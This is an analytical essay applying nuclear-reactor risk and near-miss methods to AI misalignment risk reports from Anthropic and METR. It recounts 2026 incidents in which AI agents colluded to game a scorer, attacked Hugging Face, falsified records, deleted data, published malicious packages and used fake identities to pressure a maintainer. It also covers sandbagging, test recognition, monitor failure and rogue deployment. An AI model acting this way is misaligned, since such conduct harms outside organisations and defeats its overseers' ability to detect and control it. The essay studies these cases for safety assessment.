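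Expected harm = probability that the misalignment occurs × harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls these formulas accounting identities and doubts that they are a useful way to think about the problem. The formulas are true by definition, as every fault tree is, and their usefulness depends on what the analysts put into them, as it did in the Reactor Safety Study.

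### What Anthropic rated, and on what evidence

| Kind of misalignment | Does it occur? | Harm if it does | Will safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely | No rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low expected harm (one rating for both factors) | See left | Likely |

Anthropic also rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. It argues that a back door would be hard to get past its checks and that few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz objects that someone might introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and cause something much worse.

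Anthropic bases its rating for known misalignment on what it has observed. Its models have misbehaved, but it thinks they were trying to do well at their assigned tasks, and it has found no sign of hidden aims. It concedes that a model quietly holding back effort would be hard to catch.

Anthropic gives four arguments against pervasive misalignment in its current models. Earlier Claude models, trained in similar ways, did not show it. When Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the resulting behaviour was conspicuous. The current models' training seems unlikely to have made them pervasively misaligned, and the tests in Anthropic's "alignment assessment" did not find pervasive misalignment. Anthropic judges it "unlikely" on each of two arguments alone, "somewhat unlikely" on each of the other two, and "very unlikely" on all four together.

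That step is valid only if the arguments are reasonably independent. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a model has a hidden fault, and each argument alone would divide the odds by four. Four independent arguments would reduce the odds to 1 to 256, a probability of about 0.4%. But if all four would fail for the same reason, together they would lower the odds little more than one would, leaving the probability near 20%. These numbers are invented, since Anthropic gives none. The ratings do not establish how independent the arguments are.

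A further weakness of the alignment assessment is that Anthropic knows what its own tests measure, so its training may come to favour models that pass them. Anthropic considered this concern and thought it minor, while Mowshowitz thinks it deserves more weight. Claude raises it too, in a review of the assessment that it wrote at Anthropic's request and that Anthropic printed in the report.

Anthropic makes a similar case against context-dependent misalignment, but with less confidence, which is appropriate because tests are by definition more likely to miss it. Mowshowitz doubts that this kind is any less dangerous, since the narrow condition might be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. Anthropic also argues that current models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe by any of the eight pathways, because a model would have to get many things right.

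Anthropic's main argument that its safeguards would work reverses this reasoning. Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause harm would probably have to try more than once, that many of its attempts would occur where Anthropic monitors, and that staff would detect at least one and then stop it. Repeated attempts do make detection more likely if they are independent. A monitor that catches one attempt in five would miss ten in a row about 11% of the time. But if the monitor cannot recognise the kind of action being attempted, it will miss all ten, which is the common-cause problem again.

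The weakest rating in the table is probably "somewhat likely" for the prevention of harm from pervasive misalignment. Mowshowitz points out that if such misalignment exists, every test that should have found it has missed it, so the safeguards are unlikely to be working as Anthropic believes. The rating has to be conditional on that failure. Anthropic is cautious here and relies mainly on such misalignment being improbable. The row also has no rating for harm, although harm would presumably be greatest there.

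### One premise under most of the claims

Anthropic's Claim 1 is that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to evaluate and oversee them. This claim corresponds to no single factor in the formulas but supports most of them, because Anthropic repeatedly reasons that it would have seen signs of misalignment if there were any. According to Mowshowitz, the company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

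An invented example shows what a shared premise does to a product. Suppose the three factors for one kind of misalignment are each 0.1, with harm measured as a fraction of the worst case. They multiply to 0.001. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the models do have strong covert capabilities, and that each factor would then be 0.5. The product in that case is 0.125, and the total becomes:

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.125 ≈ 0.007

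The total is seven times the original figure, and 87% of it comes from the one case in twenty where the premise is false. Halving the chance that the premise is false would lower the total by 43%, while halving all three factors in the case where it is true would lower it by only about 12%. If the real numbers are anything like these, Anthropic would learn more from one good test of Claim 1 than from further evidence for any of the claims that depend on it.

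Good tests of Claim 1 are hard to design. Anthropic's evidence is that its models do badly at disguising their actions, misbehaving only at selected moments, leaving things out of their written reasoning, and reasoning without writing it down. Most of this evidence comes from evaluations, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise an evaluation and do badly on purpose. Anthropic lists both possibilities among the limitations of its assessment, along with the chance that capabilities and inclinations change suddenly as models grow. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now and will become less so.

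### The term for pathways nobody listed

Kaplan and Garrick advise giving unknown scenarios their own term and a probability, but Anthropic's formula includes only the term. Anthropic argues that the term is small, in effect, because it thought carefully about what could go wrong and found these eight pathways.

The list has already changed once. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes an earlier assessment with nine pathways, which the summary of Bowman's talk calls "representative". A representative list can be very useful for choosing safeguards, but it does not show that the risk from omitted pathways is negligible.

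A stronger objection, from Mowshowitz, is that Anthropic designed its defences with these eight dangers in mind, so their apparent success against the eight is weak evidence that they would stop a ninth. The eight would be a fair sample only if Anthropic had not prepared for them specifically. American reactor regulators made a similar mistake when they prepared for large pipe breaks and assumed that this covered small ones.

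Claim 1 is Anthropic's nearest equivalent to the reactor analysts' assurance that even an unlisted accident would have to melt the fuel. If every route to catastrophe requires the model to hide what it is doing, then a model that cannot hide is safe even on routes nobody has listed. But the reactor analysts' assurance rests on physics, while Claim 1 rests on an assumption about how AI systems would cause harm. A model could do harm openly, faster than people respond, or as a side effect of a task that looks legitimate. Mowshowitz says even a complete lack of covert capabilities would not give him high assurance, because other routes would remain.

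### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's overall rating rose over ten months. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models the company had deployed by the summer of 2025. The February 2026 report focused on Claude Opus 4.6, and in April Anthropic published a separate assessment of a stronger model, Mythos Preview.

| Assessment | Main models | Overall risk from misaligned actions |
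|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models deployed by summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

In August, Anthropic moved its rating from "very low" to "low" without deriving the change from the formulas. According to Mowshowitz, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that summer's cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. Moving the rating was the right response to surprising events, but it also suggests that the overall rating was partly a separate judgement, which the company could adjust without saying which factor had changed.

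The parts could not easily have added up to "very low" either, because Anthropic rated engineered misalignment alone as low, and a sum of harms cannot be smaller than one of its terms. Mowshowitz noticed this and would lean towards "medium", though he says he knows of no strict definition of any of these words.

Anthropic had also changed the event it was assessing. In February, its threat model included innocent mistakes by a model in high-stakes situations. By August, according to Mowshowitz, it excluded honest mistakes and concentrated on intentional harm. A narrower event should be less likely, other things being equal, so the rise in the risk rating from "very low" to "low" may understate how much Anthropic's assessment of the danger had grown.

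### METR agrees with the rating but not the argument

On 20 October, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Their best guess, in agreement with Anthropic, was that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, because of examples the company had withheld from the public version.

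The doubt about detection is the most damaging of these criticisms. If Anthropic's method would have produced a rating of "low" whether or not the risk was low, the rating is not evidence of low risk, even if it is correct.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made only minor changes, none to their conclusions. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced wider access for outside evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

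Two assessors can agree on the total risk but disagree widely about the factors that produce it. In another invented example, Anthropic's three factors are 0.1 for the probability of misalignment, 0.1 for the harm it could do and 0.1 for the failure of safeguards. A reviewer with less faith in alignment training and safeguards puts misalignment and safeguard failure at 0.5 each, but thinks current models are so limited that the harm factor is only 0.004. Both products are 0.001. If a later model is capable enough for the harm factor to reach 1, Anthropic's total rises to 0.01 and the reviewer's to 0.25. The two could therefore want very different precautions for that model, even though both call today's risk low.

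METR (2026) had taken a similar position in May, when it reviewed the February report's chapter on automated research. In that chapter, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophe at "very low", relying partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own later tests had found the model incapable of automating research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so.

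### A second assessment, at four companies

METR's own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI.

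METR organised its evidence into means (the harmful actions that agents were able to take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to find it and shut it down.

METR's reviewers probably give so much weight to limited capabilities because means, motive and opportunity are the inputs to an AND gate. If any one is missing, the accident cannot happen, however uncertain the other two are. Means are also much easier to establish than motive, because evaluators can give a model difficult tasks and watch it fail, provided that it is trying. But this argument holds only while models' capabilities remain limited, and METR expected rogue deployments to become considerably more robust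 within months.

In a progress report that June, METR (2026) wrote that the depth of access had let it make a statement "bounding risk without the caveats needed by previous projects". The statement bounds what agents could do but does not give a probability. "Plausibly" is no better defined than "low", and a reader could take it to mean anything from 5% to 60%.

The companies could not veto the final report, though they could remove private information about themselves. They could also leave the pilot silently at any time before approving the use of that information. All four named companies stayed, but outsiders would not know if a fifth had left after a bad result. Reactor owners, by contrast, must report their near misses. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions, and that its need for good relations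 with the companies affected the pilot's design.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is some evidence for Anthropic's conclusions, because METR had run its own tests on Claude models. But the October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's document, and both organisations infer what the models cannot do largely from testing them. If models were hiding their abilities, both organisations would make the same mistake.

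### Words against numbers

Describing likelihood in words avoids the false precision of the preprint's 12.8%, and people are unlikely to quote "somewhat likely to be mitigated" as a scientific result.

But Anthropic's method requires multiplication and addition, and there is no rule for multiplying "unlikely" by "low". If one reader takes each of three low ratings to mean 20% and another takes it to mean 2%, their products are 8 in 1,000 and 8 in a million, which differ by a factor of a thousand even though both readers accept the same report. A verbal rating can also stay the same while the risk rises. Anthropic said in April that the risk had gone up, but the rating was still "very low".

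Ratings such as "low" also have to support a decision that depends on the size of the risk. In February, Anthropic cited its low ratings in concluding that its continued development of AI passed a cost-benefit test for society. Because the catastrophes in question include threats to human existence, a risk of one in 100 and a risk of one in 100,000 could easily lead to opposite conclusions, yet many people would call either one low. This is the most demanding use of absolute risk, and an undefined word supports it no better than an unreliable number does.

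Anthropic did give a number for its early-warning threshold on automated research, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a result of automation. It thought it had not reached that point by July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after METR had seen extensive private data, agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Because the threshold is a number, outsiders can follow this dispute and look for evidence that would settle it, which they could not do if the dispute were over whether a risk is "low" or "very low".

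Anthropic could keep its verbal ratings and define each as a range of probabilities, as Wisakanto and colleagues did with their likelihood bands. "Low" might mean between one in 1,000 and one in 100 over the following year, for a catastrophe of a stated size. The ranges would be wide and some would be wrong, but a reader could multiply them and see how wide the result was. The most useful range would be for the chance that Claim 1 is false. If Anthropic put that chance near 5%, readers would know that most of the other ratings hardly affect the total.

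## The AI agent incidents of 2026 read as near misses

In the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating in August 2026, AI agents attacked real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. None caused a catastrophe. They are the best candidates AI risk analysts have for the kind of near-miss analysis that the NRC applies to reactors.

### What happened and who investigated

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of software in a specified way. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the targets could not be broken into that way, which the benchmark's makers had not intended. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000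 messages and files. Many were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows they knew the attack was outside their task. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were copies of its public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

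OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems, and the company found a fourth in August. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model mistook a real company for a fictional target with the same name, copied its data and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations in the July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

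The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

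Outside investigators had very different access to these cases. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, where they interviewed nine of its researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI chose the period under study and could redact non-public information. The agreed scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done anything worse. The transcripts were so long that GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled them. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, so the investigation had a common-cause weakness of its own. OpenAI ran a separate inquiry, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names the security firm CrowdStrike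 as one of the advisers that checked its key findings.

Anthropic investigated its cases with Irregular, the company that had built the tests. It then gave METR broader terms than OpenAI had given. METR got an initial eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for staff to share confidential information. AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the UK test in October, and AISI planned a further review by METR.

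### From one in five to one in 120 million

| What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| UK test: Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions | 9 of 43, or 21% |
| UK test: GPT-5.6 Sol runs with unsanctioned actions | 1 of 35, or 3% |
| UK test: the same for the other five models | 0 of 44 |
| Anthropic's simulated copy of one incident: severely harmful actions by Mythos 5 | About 80% |
| The same simulation with two newer Claude models | About 30% |
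| Claude incidents among all the transcripts Anthropic finally searched | 4 in 481 million, or 1 in 120 million |

The rate in the first row is about 25 million times the rate in the last. Chance explains almost none of the gap, because the 95% interval is about 11% to 35% for the first row and about one in 440 million to one in 47 million for the last.

The UK figure counts runs, while Anthropic's counts incidents, one of which consisted of four runs. Counting runs in both cases changes Anthropic's rate only to one in 69 million, so most of the gap must come from how often a model had the opportunity to attack. In every UK run, a capable model had an attack to carry out, an open internet connection and no filters against cyberattacks. The 481 million transcripts included training runs, tests unrelated to hacking and logs of minor subtasks, and most of them offered no comparable opportunity.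 Searching such a broad set of transcripts makes sense for finding missed cases, but their total number has little meaning as a denominator.

Reactor analysts would separate how often a plant needs a pump from how often the pump fails when needed. The UK test's 21% resembles a failure rate per demand, while Anthropic's one in 120 million combines the two quantities. To separate them, Anthropic would have to know how many transcripts gave a model the chance to attack a real system. A first automated pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as a web address, but the published figures don't establish how many of these were real opportunities. If all of them were, models took about one in 1.3 million. If only 35 were, models took one in five, as in the UK test.

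The 21% figure for Mythos 5 also depends on the test conditions. Some of the UK tasks had faulty instructions that put the intended solution off limits. In ten such runs, Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route seven times, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI has since changed the test conditions. It paused its riskiest tests, then tightened internet access and added live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

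The interval of 11% to 35% is too narrow because it assumes that the runs were independent. One agent in the UK test left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. The agents in the OpenAI incident were even less independent. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours before the attack, over 90% soon joined it. Counting them as hundreds of separate failures would be like counting the three meltdowns at Fukushima as three independent accidents, but counting them as one failure would hide how many agents were involved. Before METR's report, the public account mentioned one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

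The incident counts are uncertain too. Anthropic's first search, of 141,006 runs, missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a group of transcripts with internet access. The wider search found all four again and nothing else as severe, which is reassuring. But Claude did the second stage of the reading, and Anthropic could measure how much Claude overlooks only by planting known incidents among the transcripts. Other organisations certainly had more cases. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens across the major AI companies.

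### Scoring an incident

The precursor method starts from which barriers failed and which held. An analyst can establish much of this for the 2026 incidents:

| Barrier | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Claude incidents | UK test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own training | Failed in about 700 agents | Failed, though one model later stopped | Failed in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs |
| Isolation from the internet | Failed | Missing by mistake | Left out on purpose |
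| Filters against cyberattacks | Off for GPT-5.6 Sol | Off | Off |
| Monitoring by the tester | Outside METR's scope | Noticed nothing until a later search | Raised the alarm on 28 July |
| The target's own defences | Failed, then cut the agents off on 13 July | Failed | A human reviewer refused the code |

Some of the failure probabilities can also be estimated. Anthropic checked whether the safeguards in its released products would have stopped its first three incidents. The filters would have blocked all three, and a second safeguard, for autonomous coding, would have blocked two. With only three cases, the 95% upper bound on the filters' miss rate is still 63%. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted that reasoning. Multiplying the failure probabilities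 of the model's training and that monitor would have badly underestimated the risk, because the two failures were not independent.

AI analysts can also rerun part of a near miss, which reactor analysts cannot do. In one of the Claude incidents, an internal research model broke off its attack after realising that its target was real, and in July Anthropic cited this as grounds for cautious optimism. Anthropic later restarted the model from points in the recorded incident, and it kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck. METR could not try this with the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it.

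The method cannot be applied to the next step, because there is no agreed list of what must still fail between an attack on Hugging Face and a loss of control. For a reactor, analysts know which pumps, valves and people must still fail before the core melts.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one analyst thinks the agents would have needed aims beyond passing their test (1 in 100), a way to keep running after OpenAI ended their runs (1 in 20) and a way to evade the security teams hunting for them (1 in 10). The conditional probability is then 1 in 20,000. A second analyst thinks that wanting to pass the test is motive enough, and puts the other two steps at 1 in 5 and 1 in 4. That gives 1 in 20, a thousand times higher. Nothing in METR's findings rules out either view, but only the second estimate would make the incident a significant precursor on the NRC's scale. The three estimates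 for the Browns Ferry fire differed by a factor of more than a hundred, even though those analysts could inspect the plant.

It is unclear which barrier, if any, ended the OpenAI attack. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. The analyst could give monitoring some credit if OpenAI's staff or software detected the agents, but no safeguard deserves credit if their time ran out.

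The method works better for a top event closer to the incident. In the UK test, an analyst could ask how close the malicious code came to reaching the project's users. The remaining barriers were the maintainer's review and whatever checks users make before they install an update. Researchers could measure how often reviewers approve disguised malicious code, which would give a measured conditional probability. AISI thought that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

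### How near the OpenAI incident came

Without a tree, people have had to judge for themselves how close the incident came to loss of control. *Why some experts increasingly fear AI will take over* (Tidy, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, who wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

The share of required failures that have already occurred is not the probability of a takeover. If a takeover required six failures and three had happened, the incident would be halfway there however likely the other three were. The chance of completing the sequence would be 1 in 8 if each remaining failure had a 1 in 2 chance of happening, and 1 in 1,000 if each had a 1 in 10 chance.

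METR's findings give Cotra's view considerable support. The agents worked together for days, and some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. They also researched ways to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small falsified entries. But everything METR found the agents doing was aimed at getting a passing score. When agents wrote about falsifying records, they meant to fool the automated scorer and did not mention people. OpenAI had never switched on the part of the scoring they were trying to defeat.

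The readings therefore differ on whether agents like these would go further for a larger goal, or for the same goal with more at stake. That question was outside METR's scope, so the best evidence on the incident cannot settle the main disagreement.

Anthropic gives a milder reading of its own four cases. It calls them serious, but says that each involved a single model working on its assigned task, with no coordination and no attempt to hide evidence. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, but it withdrew that view in September because it had relied on what the models said they believed. The UK test, which the September assessment did not cover, is less reassuring about coordination and concealment. When someone challenged Mythos 5 in that test, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and one agent left public messages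 offering to work with others.

### Why newer models attacked less often

AISI and Anthropic both found that newer Claude models did much less of this in simulations than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised they were being tested.

If training caused the fall from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's simulation, one barrier has become considerably stronger, but if the newer models only recognised the test, that barrier may be no better than before.

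Recognising a test could also raise the measured rate. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. They might have held back on a real network, in which case 30% would be too high. But there are reasons to distrust such statements. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other developers' models and advise evaluators to count such attacks as important evidence of misalignment even when the model claims to be in a simulation.

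Anthropic has some evidence for its explanation, but it comes from a different evaluation, in which adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning. Newer models also do not always behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than two of its predecessors. Until someone can show how much of the fall to 30% came from better training and how much from models recognizing the test, an analyst should not lower the estimated risk because of it.

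### The records that analysts would need

Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. The Claude cases fit that description, since the earliest dated from January and came to light in August. METR has proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to independent investigation. To support precursor analysis, the logs would have to contain:

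1. every unauthorised action by a model against an outside system or a safeguard, whether or not it did any harm, under a definition that all companies share;
2. the number of runs, or hours of operation, in which a model had a comparable opportunity, broken down by model version, internet access, active filters and whether the task was solvable;
3. the number of incidents, runs and agents as separate counts, with a note of any contact between agents;
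4. the state of every barrier (absent, switched off, failed, held or not needed) and what ended the incident;
5. how the incident came to light, how long that took, and what share of planted incidents the same search finds;
6. what the model wrote about whether it was in a test, and the results of any reruns, which means keeping the model available to investigators.

AI companies already hold most of the second item, which for reactors was years of operation. AISI published part of it by giving the number of runs for the two models involved, which makes its 21% easier to interpret than the one in 120 million. AISI said in August that it was also auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. The results would be most useful if they included the number of runs in which a model had a comparable opportunity to behave this way.

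Even complete logs would not provide an event tree for the later steps. To build one, developers, outside evaluators and the operators of likely targets would have to agree on which barriers remain after an agent breaks into an outside system and what would count as each one failing. They should do this before the next incident. After Three Mile Island, the industry and the regulator already knew how the accidents had ended when they argued over which equipment and repairs deserved credit.
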